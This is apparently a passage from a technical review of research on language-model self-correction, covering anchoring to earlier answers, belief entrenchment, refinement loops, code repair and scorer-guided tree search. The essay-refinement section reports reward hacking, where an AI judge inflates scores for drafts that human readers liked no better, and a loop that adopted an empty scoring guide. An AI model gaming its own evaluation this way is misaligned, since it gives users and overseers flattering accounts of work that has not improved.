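Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first choice and 13.1% when it could. Some of the changes made when the choice was hidden are only random variation between two attempts, but the confidence figures are harder to explain that way. With blank advice, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right on average when the first choice was hidden. When the choice was visible, which gave Gemma no new information about the city, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high and it never changed its answer.

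This attachment depended on whose answer it was. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when it saw no answer. Gemma also didn't blindly copy the answer it saw. In a simpler task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and when the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. These questions are about as easy as Tsui's one-step questions, on which models recovered from only half of the errors in their own replies. The new turn and the explicit offer to change the answer may have helped Gemma, but so may the advice, some of which pointed to the right number.

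*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) found a similar bias towards earlier choices. The bias increased when agents perceived that they were in control, and it may be weaker in larger models.

Opposing advice had the opposite effect and moved Gemma too far. A rational reasoner would use Bayes' rule, which combines the confidence it started with and the reliability of the advice. Suppose it is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should become

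(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

and it should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first choice, opposing advice lowered its confidence by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule requires, on average. In this example, a fall of that size would leave it 37% confident, and it would switch. Agreeing advice raised its confidence by only 1.1 times the right amount.

Gemma even gave weight to worthless advice. An adviser that is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma usually switched unless it was more than 77% confident in its answer. The threshold was 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70% accuracy. A rational reasoner would keep any answer in which its confidence exceeded the adviser's accuracy.

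When Gemma could see its first choice, it still overreacted to opposing advice, by a factor of about 2.0, but its bias toward that choice partly masked the overreaction. Its final confidence was 9 points too high, compared with 30 points too low when it could not see the choice. Hiding a model's earlier answer from it can therefore remove one bias but leave another that the first had been offsetting.

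GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, showed the same attachment to their earlier answers. GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice, but the researchers could not check this for o1-preview because OpenAI did not provide its probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. But simple deference would also make models overreact to agreement, and Gemma hardly did.

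Newer models are less easily swayed in some settings. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gave frontier models wrong suggestions from a user, some as tentative as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." These influenced only 0.6% to 5.9% of answers to trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of answers to questions about common misconceptions. The models had not yet given an answer, so the result concerns only their sensitivity to suggestions.

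*SIRIS* (2026) had 13 recent models decide whether to keep research recommendations when the simulator behind them contained errors, and then review their own decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 decisions and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. GPT-6 Astra improved mainly by restoring valid recommendations it had first abandoned. These models could revise their first answers, but Terra's revisions brought almost no net benefit.

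### Predictable changes of belief

A model can also become more committed to a view as it reasons, even without advice. It is hard to tell from one example whether this is a bias, since the model may have found good arguments for its view. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked for a pattern across many questions.

Their test relies on a property of rational belief. If a reasoner knows that further thought will probably raise its belief from 80% to 83%, it should already believe 83%. Its next change should therefore average zero, whatever its present belief:

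E[Δ*b* | *b*] = 0

Here *b* is the present belief, as a probability, and Δ*b* is the next change. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. To test for it, He and colleagues fit a straight line to the changes,

Δ*b* = β₀ + β₁*b* + error

and use the slope β₁ as the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further than low ones, which He and colleagues interpret as entrenchment.

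Suppose a model starts with beliefs of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on four questions and ends with 17%, 39%, 61% and 83%. The changes are −3, −1, +1 and +3 points. Each extra 20 points of starting belief adds 2 points to the change, so the score is 0.1. A rational reasoner would raise some beliefs of 80% and lower others, and its score over many questions would be close to zero.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, in three domains: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions.

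These scores apply to a single reasoning step, so the effect can build up. If a score of 0.1 held for ten steps and beliefs moved away from 50%, a belief of 60% would rise to about 76%. With the forecasting average of 0.037, it would reach only 64%.

Good reasoning can also produce a positive Martingale Score. If a model starts out too cautious and gives 60% to events that happen 80% of the time, good reasoning should raise its estimates. He et al. partly address this by comparing Martingale Scores with accuracy, which they measure with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, and it is 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Across the forecasting setups, Martingale Scores further from zero went with worse (higher) Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, the trend went from a Brier score slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero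 to slightly above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04.

He and colleagues found the link to accuracy in forecasts that were all close to guessing, and did not establish it for the decisions on papers. Reasoning also moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so a model can have a positive score and still benefit from thinking longer.

The measured beliefs are GPT-4o's estimates, not the models' internal probabilities. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and judged, as an outside observer, how likely the proposition was after each step. Its estimates agreed well with those of two people on a small sample (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72). The score is best understood as a measure of how one-sided the written reasoning becomes to a reader.

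Instructions made only a small difference to the average score. Models told to consider that they might be wrong averaged 0.072, compared with 0.075 with no such prompt. Models told to argue only for their existing view averaged 0.082, and the effect of this prompt was clearest in forecasting. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model in the main test, was the least entrenched.

Debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides, reduced entrenchment in the overall analysis. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 entrenchment scores for debate were below zero, and none differed significantly from zero. But for decisions on papers, debate gave a higher score than step-by-step reasoning in 13 of 18 comparisons. Debate is therefore not a reliable remedy when the question depends on judgement.

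### Whether this is all anchoring

In all these experiments, a model's earlier output affects its later judgement more than it should. This differs from the classic anchoring experiment, in which a wheel of fortune produced a number that nobody had proposed as an answer. Contextual drag is closer to that experiment because it also occurs with drafts by other models. The attachment that Kumaran and colleagues found disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model. They conclude that it comes from a drive for self-consistency and not from anchoring to any earlier answer. A draft's content can therefore influence a model whoever wrote it, and a model can also give extra weight to its own claims.

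That extra weight may have several causes. Moving the error to the user's turn and adding "Wait" both helped Tsui's models, but apparently through different internal processes. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes another explanation, based on how an error spreads through attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. *The Self-Correction Illusion* found no signal in the model's final layer that predicted when a correction would succeed.

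The results for reasoning models also suggest more than one cause. These models had almost no blind spot in Tsui's tests, yet o1-preview stuck to its earlier answers when they were visible, and longer reasoning did not reliably make ratings fairer in Khullar and colleagues' study. Training on corrections may teach a model to interrupt a faulty solution but not to judge a finished one impartially.

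Overreaction to criticism does not fit the idea of anchoring, because an anchored reasoner changes its mind too little. It also limits the benefit of making models more willing to change their answers, since they may then give up correct ones, just as agents can damage good work when a reviewer falsely accuses them of a mistake. An agent that has counted 1,200 customers because of duplicate rows may defend the figure when it reviews its own notes. If a reviewer says only that the count is wrong, the agent may change it, but it might just as easily abandon a correct count of 1,000. Using a judge that sees the table and the query in a new conversation avoids the problem of the agent defending its own figure, and a reviewer who points to the duplicate rows gives the agent a reason to change only the wrong count.

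## Experiments with complete refinement loops

The experiments with planted drafts each test one part of a refinement loop. A complete loop also has a rule for when to stop. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether complete loops improve answers, and much of the argument was about the stopping rule.

### The early dispute

Madaan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 criticise and rewrite their own work on seven tasks, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. On some tasks, specific feedback mattered much more than generic feedback or none. For example, when ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and 0% with no feedback. But on school mathematics, no model gained more than 0.2 points unless an outside source identified the wrong answers.

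Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced other reported gains in reasoning to the same kind of help. In those earlier experiments, the loop stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one. Huang and colleagues ran loops of up to two rounds with and without this rule:

| Model and task | First answer | Loop stopped by the correct answer | Loop without the correct answer |
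|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

A loop that stops at the correct answer never changes a correct answer to a wrong one, so refinement can raise accuracy but not lower it. On multiple-choice questions, such as the common-sense ones, each extra round also rules out an option.

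Huang and colleagues then compared methods that used the same number of answers. Three copies of a model debated for two rounds, producing nine answers, and scored 83.0% on school mathematics. A majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. They also found that one of the large gains in *Self-Refine* depended on a weak first prompt. The task was to write a text containing a long list of given words. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. With fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

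Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024 and found no convincing case in which a model improved its answers to general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to write. Loops did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the output of a program, or after training on large sets of corrections, often more than 100,000. They also worked on tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

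Newer models sometimes do more damage than older ones when they revise their answers. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked models "Are you sure?" after they had answered yes-or-no questions. Among OpenAI's models, the share of correct answers that were abandoned fell from 34.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 13.2% for o1-preview. In the Llama family, it rose from 26.5% for Llama-2-7B to 58.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. All four models lost accuracy overall. Models may take "Are you sure?" as a hint that the answer is wrong, since it affected the internal states of Llama-3-8B in much the same way as "You are wrong." By 2026, Liu and Meng had measured gains without outside feedback in two reasoning models, but the larger gain was only 3.4 points. The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong for some newer models, although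 unaided revision still adds little.

### Essay scores and human readers

An essay has no correct answer that could stop a refinement loop, so the outcome depends on the judge's opinion. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's scores with the ratings of human readers. The experiment started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay.

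Three human readers rated each version using the same scoring guide. All the readers had a background in the humanities, and none saw two versions from the same run. Pan and colleagues also had a second copy of the model rate each version alone, without the conversation that produced it.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. In later rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the readers' and stayed high in the last round, when the readers' scores fell. The copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the readers' throughout. GPT-3.5 could therefore rate these essays roughly as people did, and the judge's scores were inflated because it took part in the loop.

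The readers' scores kept rising with the judge's only for grammar and punctuation. The readers' scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or fell in the last few. A loop that stopped at a certain overall score would have approved late drafts that readers liked no better than earlier ones. Pan and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. The term usually refers to training, but here the model's weights never changed.

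One of their sample runs shows how this can happen. A student had written about learning to lead a choral speaking team, and the judge asked for deeper reflection on what the experience meant. The author added two sentences at the end about building trust and "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration." The essay had already made this point, but the judge raised its depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered depth to 8 and detail from 9 to 7. Since scores for identical text can differ by two points, the evidence for inflation has to come from averages over the 92 runs with each model.

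Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds of the conversation the author and the judge could each see. When both saw one round, the judge's scores drifted away from the readers' scores, and when both saw three, they drifted further. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge's scores and the readers' scores was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared conversation leads both roles to misread the scoring guide in the same way.

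The results don't clearly fit the simpler explanation that the judge gives higher scores when it sees that the author has followed its advice. If that were the cause, a judge that saw three rounds should have inflated its scores whatever the author saw. But with only 23 essays in each setting, there may still have been a gap that the experiment was too small to detect.

GPT-4 drifted less. It also scored the middle drafts higher than the readers did, but the readers' scores rose again in the later rounds. Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem, because *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that the errors behind inflated scores carry over between model families. It also reports that "de-anchoring" the judge, which is meant to stop the answer under review from influencing the verdict, can prevent these errors.

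The measure of quality can also break down completely. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote the instructions for a model that rated code. The loop kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One version replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then returned text without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the original ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop adopted the empty guide.

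### Code repair with and without history

Tests are a more reliable standard for a refinement loop than a judge's opinion. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* used tests to compare two kinds of repair loop. In one, the models saw only a critique, and in the other they saw the full history of earlier attempts and feedback.

The history did not raise the share of programs that recovered, and on competition-level tasks it lowered that share by 7.5 percentage points. This agrees with Verma's finding that models do worse on a retry when they can see their failed program, and extends it to much larger models.

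After the first repair, programs that would eventually recover already had a test pass rate 46 percentage points higher than those that never did. A first repair that achieves little is therefore a useful sign that the loop is stuck.

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-5.3 Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. When these models guided their own repairs over five passes, they solved most of the problems they would ever solve in the first two. In the last three, they returned to the same places in the code and made similar changes. More reasoning did not help, and for most models it made the results worse because they used up their token budget before writing any code. The token limit may therefore explain part of that result.

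Removing the history creates a different problem if the loop also has no tests. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) repeatedly asked two small models to find and fix bugs in programs that people had submitted to programming competitions. The models saw only the current program, not the results of the hidden tests that measured whether it worked.

Both models kept reporting bugs in programs that had none. In runs that started from working programs, with one small edit at a time and no randomness, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke a working program 29.3% of the time and repaired a faulty one 6.2% of the time. By the threshold for improvement, a loop with these rates helps only if fewer than about 17% of the programs already work. Qwen2.5-7B did worse, breaking working programs 42.4% of the time and repairing faulty ones 4.1% of the time. Rewriting the whole file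 did less damage. In runs that started from faulty programs, Gemini's full rewrites repaired a faulty program 10.1% of the time and broke a working one 7.3% of the time.

Many of the loops never settled on a final program. The model made a change, removed it, and later made it again. Some of these cycles alternated between a working program and a broken one. A loop with no history and no randomness cannot escape such a cycle, because the same program always leads to the same edit.

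Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen's internal states that corresponds to the verdict "this code has a bug". When they steered the model away from it, the model stopped editing completely. It left the working programs intact but also fixed none of the faulty ones, so making it less willing to edit did not help it tell good code from bad.

### Shallow and deep errors

A loop's success also depends on the kind of mistake it has to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested three models on 500 of the more complex problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model then tried to correct its own wrong answers, first in a single attempt and then, in a separate test, in up to three rounds.

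| Model | First answers right | Errors | Corrected in one attempt | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 29.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 26.8% | 67.9% |

The most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors. The paper explains this with an error-depth hypothesis. Weaker models make many arithmetic mistakes, which they can fix by checking again. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them come from misreading the problem or from faulty logic, which require rethinking the whole approach. Arithmetic accounted for 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

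DeepSeek corrected 5 of 30 errors when given a single attempt. The 95% confidence interval, 6% to 35%, overlaps those of both other models, so this is weak evidence of a difference. The difference over three rounds is too large to be chance. However, the models classified their own errors, and a model that does not understand its mistake may well misclassify it. DeepSeek's classification percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so they probably cover only some of its errors.

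Selection could produce the same pattern without any difference in depth. DeepSeek failed only on the 30 problems it found hardest, while GPT-3.5's 168 failures must include many easier ones. A fairer test would compare the models on problems that all of them got wrong. The experiment also retried only wrong answers, so it couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. A loop in real use has no labels showing which answers are wrong, so it would gain less.

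Other research supports one half of the hypothesis, that shallow errors seem easier to fix. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, while logic errors persisted. But the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving from round to round while the others soon stopped, so the results don't suggest that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves.

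### Feedback from a logic solver

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) used a loop in which the model receives outside feedback but controls when to stop. The model translates a problem into answer set programming, a language in which a program states facts and rules and a solver looks for solutions that satisfy them. The solver runs the program and reports an error, a solution or that no solution exists. The model reads this report and either approves the result or rewrites the program.

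Five models worked on 1,000 problems, including large logic puzzles, unusual Sudokus, planning tasks and questions about rules with exceptions. Their average accuracy was 54.6% with the first program and 78.0% with revision. They scored 51.3% when they answered directly, without the solver, so nearly all the improvement over direct answering came from the loop. However, the loop was compared with a single program per problem, so some of the gain may come just from having several attempts.

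Ishay and Lee also measured the share of approved results that were wrong. They call this the false-accept rate, but elsewhere in this subject the term "false acceptance rate" means the share of wrong results that were approved.

| Model | Accuracy without revision | Accuracy with revision | Approved results that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 93.9% | 5.1% (50 of 989) |
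| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.1% | 86.9% | 8.8% (86 of 982) |
| o4-mini | 36.6% | 82.3% | 12.4% (119 of 958) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 81.9% | 13.9% (130 of 938) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.5% | 45.0% | 37.3% (249 of 667) |

The best models approved the fewest wrong results, but most of their failures were wrong results they had approved. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved a wrong result on 50 problems and ended without approving anything on only 11. DeepSeek V3, the only one of the five that is not a reasoning model, approved a wrong result on 249 problems and ended without approval on 333. A user can see that a problem without an approved result needs more work, but approval doesn't distinguish Gemini's 50 wrong results from its 939 right ones.

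The solver's reports help explain this. Ishay and Lee classified the faulty programs that the four reasoning models wrote for the logic puzzles and Sudokus. Revision reduced syntax errors from 360 to 18. Programs that ran normally but produced a wrong solution increased slightly, from 117 to 127, and their share of the failures rose from 19% to 49%. Ishay and Lee suggest that fixing the syntax errors exposed mistakes of meaning that those errors had hidden. The solver can detect a misplaced symbol but not a missing puzzle rule, because the program is its only source of information about the puzzle. In the customer example, a query that counts duplicate rows would also run without an error.

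Revision did not help on every task. On questions that asked whether a conclusion holds in at least one possible solution, it lowered accuracy for three of the five models and raised it for the other two. DeepSeek V3 fell from 71.0% to 55.3%, DeepSeek R1 lost three percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.5% to 93.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered nearly all of these questions correctly before revision, so it had few errors to fix and many correct answers that revision could make wrong.

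### Many loops and a vote

In Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues' *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a model writes eight independent solutions to a mathematics problem. Each solution then goes through four rounds in which the model rewrites it, criticises the new version and corrects it. No judge can end this loop. A majority vote over the eight final answers decides the result.

Refinement loops revise solutions instead of writing more because new solutions often repeat old ideas. Bilal and colleagues grouped one model's AIME 2024 solutions by similarity. On average, two solutions formed about 1.2 groups, and 32 formed only about 2.5.

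The method usually beat a majority vote over eight unrevised solutions. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 29.4% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 49.8% to 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 79.0% to 81.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The method also beat having a separate scorer choose the best of eight solutions on MATH-500, but not on every other problem set.

The comparison is unequal in compute, as Bilal and colleagues acknowledge. Generating eight solutions and refining each through four rounds of three calls takes 104 model calls, compared with eight for the simple vote. The result therefore doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that voting beat debate when both produced the same number of answers. But it does show that revision can improve a set of answers without any outside feedback, which the early critics had not found.

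The criticism step contributed little to the largest gain. When Bilal and colleagues removed it, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6% on MATH-500, 2.4 points below the full method. Most of the improvement must have come from rewriting and correcting the solutions. Some may have come from tidier formatting, because the scoring compared the text of the final answer with the correct one.

Individual corrections were unreliable, and the vote reduced the damage from the bad ones. More rounds did not always improve results. Ministral-8B scored 45.0% after two rounds and 40.0% after five on problems from the AMC, another American competition. Each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the difference is two problems.

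### Feedback, stopping rules and context

Whether a loop helps depends first on where its feedback comes from. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, seven models repaired programs after seeing the errors from running them, and all improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on one set of tasks and 16.0 to 30.0 on another. Wang-Lin and colleagues also tested models on repairing programs, but those models saw only the code and often did more harm than good. The two studies used different models and tasks, so feedback may not explain the whole gap, but the contrast fits the conditions that Kamoi and colleagues identified.

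Outside feedback cannot prevent entrenchment by itself, because it catches only the errors that its source can detect. As a loop removes those, a growing share of the remaining errors are ones that pass the check. Ishay and Lee's loop almost eliminated error messages, but the number of faulty programs on the puzzles and Sudokus fell only to about 42% of its earlier level. A developer who counted only error messages could therefore overestimate the improvement.

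The stopping rule determines what happens to those errors. If the model decides when to stop, a lenient model approves mistakes and an overcritical one keeps changing work that was already right. Running several loops for a fixed number of rounds and voting on their answers reduces the effect of any one verdict, because a mistake in one loop affects the result only if enough other loops end on the same wrong answer. This protects well against random slips, but not against a misunderstanding that most of the loops share. For example, if the model never checks for duplicate customers, eight loops may all end on 1,200.

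A judge needs the task, the evidence and the current draft. GPT-3.5 did not judge essays any better when it also saw the conversation that led to the draft, and its scores appear to have become less accurate when it shared that history with the author. The model that revises benefits more from the history, because without it a loop can undo and repeat the same edit indefinitely. But keeping full copies of failed programs in context lowered recovery on the hardest coding tasks. A short list of the changes already tried might prevent the cycles without giving the model its old mistakes to copy.

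## Experiments with tree search: when the scorer deletes every good path

A scorer's mistakes in beam search are harder to undo than a judge's mistakes in a refinement loop, because beam search deletes the partial solutions that the scorer ranks too low.

### One round of beam search

Suppose a search on the revenue question keeps the two highest-scoring of eight partial solutions at each step. It currently has one that counts the rows and gets 1,200, which is wrong, and one that removes repeated accounts before counting and gets 1,000, which is right. The model writes four continuations of each, and the scorer rates all eight. Two continuations of the wrong count score 0.91 and 0.90, and the highest-scoring continuation of the right count gets 0.89. The search keeps the first two and deletes the other six, including all four that contain the right count.

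Both survivors now rely on the figure 1,200. Low scores in later rounds won't bring the deleted work back. Beam search only ranks the current candidates against each other, and it keeps the best two even if all eight are bad.

Deletion is therefore the strongest form of commitment, because plain beam search keeps no copy of the paths it discards. An agent can correct a file or rerun a query, and a loop that keeps its history can restore an old draft.

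### A lead that disappears with more samples

Yu and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and trained a process reward model and a value model for each to guide the search.

They measured coverage, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the finished solutions is right. Coverage is the same as accuracy only when something, such as a proof checker, can reliably pick out the right solution. Otherwise a vote or a scorer has to choose, and some right answers get lost. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) had a model write eight solutions to each problem in 23 sets. On average, at least one of the eight was right for 79.8% of problems, but the majority vote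 was right for only 71.4%, and the solution with the best final score was right for 72.7%.

On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points with one finished solution per problem. At 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling caught up with the value model's search at only four solutions and led it by about 20 points at 32. It led the process reward model's search by nearly 30 points.

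The table shows DeepSeekMath's results on MATH by difficulty level. Positive numbers mean search had higher coverage. For the "unfamiliar" rows, Yu and colleagues left that level out of the training data.

| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
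| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search is supposed to save effort on hard problems, where most attempts fail, but those are the problems on which it fell furthest behind.

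The comparison favors the search in one way and repeated sampling in another. For each finished solution, the search wrote eight candidates at every step, so it generated roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling. With equal computing, its early lead would be smaller and its later deficit larger. Repeated sampling benefits because coverage is higher when solutions vary, and solutions from one search often share a beginning. If a search returned 32 versions of one right solution, the last 31 would not increase coverage.

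### Good paths that the scorer discarded

A search can fail because the model never writes a viable continuation or because the scorer discards the viable ones. To tell these causes apart, Yu and colleagues examined searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates. They had the model finish each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted a candidate as viable if any attempt reached the right answer.

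By this test, between 77% and 89% of the failed searches had at least one viable prefix and discarded all of them. The range covers both models and the unfamiliar problems, but only searches guided by the value model. The test is also easy to pass. A poor prefix with a 1% chance of success would pass about 15% of the time on MATH, so a good scorer would probably have ranked some of the discarded prefixes low too.

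When Yu and colleagues increased the number of first-round candidates up to 256, more problems had at least one viable candidate, but the scorer's success at keeping one improved only slightly, levelled off or fell.

Yu and colleagues got better results when they drew the survivors at random, with higher-scored candidates more likely to survive. A temperature setting controlled how strongly the scores counted. The highest temperature raised the share of rounds that kept a viable prefix by 6.1 points on ordinary MATH problems and by 11.2 points on the unfamiliar ones. If scores lie between 0 and 1, as the value model's training encourages, this temperature makes the best candidate at most about 10% more likely to survive than the worst. An almost random choice therefore kept a viable prefix more often than taking the scorer's top eight did. They measured this improvement round by round and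 did not report whether it led to more solved problems.

### Why the top score is often a lucky error

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) offers a statistical explanation. A noisy scorer overrates some candidates and underrates others by chance. Choosing the highest score favours overrated candidates, and the more bad candidates there are, the larger the biggest overestimate among them tends to be.

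Suppose a search keeps only the best-scored candidate. One prefix is viable and has a true value of 1, while all its rivals have a true value of 0. Each score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the viable prefix scores below 1.5 and at least one rival scores above 1.5, the search must pick a rival.

The viable prefix scores below the line if its noise is less than 0.5, which happens 69% of the time. A rival needs noise above 1.5 to score above the line, which happens 6.7% of the time. But the chance that at least one of seven rivals scores above the line is 1 − 0.933⁷, or 38%. The chance of a wrong pick is therefore at least 0.69 × 0.38, or about 0.27. With 63 rivals, at least one scores above the line 98.7% of the time, and the chance of a wrong pick is at least 0.68.

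Joo and Klabjan's general bound has the same two factors. With *m* viable prefixes and *n* others,

*P*(wrong pick) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)ᵐ × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)ⁿ]

Here σ is the size of the noise, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Γ is the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any other before noise is added, including any consistent bias in the scorer. The cut-off λ is the height of the line above the viable prefix, and the bound holds for every λ.

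The bound is loose. In the example, the exact chance of a wrong pick is about 61% with 7 rivals and 89% with 63. Keeping more than one candidate helps. If the search keeps eight of the 64, it loses the single viable prefix only when at least eight rivals outscore it, and the chance of that is about 57%, down from 89% when it keeps one.

The risk is greatest in the early steps if the scores are noisiest there. Joo and Klabjan assume they are, and Cinquin and colleagues' measurements give that some support. In their tests, the correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. If the noise in the example doubles to 2 and the cut-off rises to 1 to match, the bound for seven rivals rises from 27% to 49%. The risk also compounds with each round.

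Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, used a similar argument to estimate how many candidates a scorer can handle. Their limit is

1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

where Δ is the true lead of the one right candidate. Beyond this number, the best score among the wrong candidates is on average higher than the right one's. The limit is about 3 candidates when the lead equals the noise, 8 when it is twice the noise and 91 when it is three times the noise, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

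Both calculations make wider search look worse than it has to be because they add wrong candidates without adding viable ones. A model that writes more candidates usually writes more viable ones too. In the example, if the pool grows from 8 candidates with 1 viable to 64 with 8 viable, the chance of a wrong pick falls from 61% to 43%. Extra candidates raise the risk only when they reduce the viable share of the pool or when the scorer's errors are not independent.

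Independent noise also can't explain why an almost random choice did better in Yu and colleagues' experiment. If viable candidates have higher true values and every score has the same kind of noise, taking the top scores is never worse than choosing at random. Their scorer probably made the same errors on similar candidates. If it overrates one way of starting a problem, continuations of that start can fill all of the top eight places.

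### Keeping a varied set of survivors

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, is aimed at shared errors of this kind. It chooses the set of survivors with the highest value of

(sum of the scores) − *B* × √(sum of *K*ᵢⱼ over all pairs in the set)

*K*ᵢⱼ measures how similar two prefixes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, based on the scorer's internal representation of the text. The sum counts each pair in both orders and each prefix with itself. *B* estimates how wrong the scores may be, and the method sets it from how much the scores vary along each path. The name comes from the worst-case reasoning behind the formula. If similar prefixes have similar errors, the second term is the most by which the scorer could have overrated the whole set, so the method maximises the lowest total value the set might have.

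In the revenue example, suppose *B* is 0.1 and the top two candidates are nearly identical, while the one with the right count, which scored 0.89, is unrelated to them. The top two together get 1.81 − 0.1 × √4, or 1.61. The top candidate and the one with the right count get 1.80 − 0.1 × √2, or about 1.66. Maximin search keeps the second pair, so the right count survives even though the scorer still underrates it.

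Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search on GSM8K, MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems. They ran two small models on each of the four problem sets, with budgets of 16 and 64 parallel solutions, for a total of 16 settings. Maximin search had the best accuracy in 14 of them, including four ties. The table shows the MATH-500 results. Best-of-N selection generates complete solutions independently and returns the one with the highest score.

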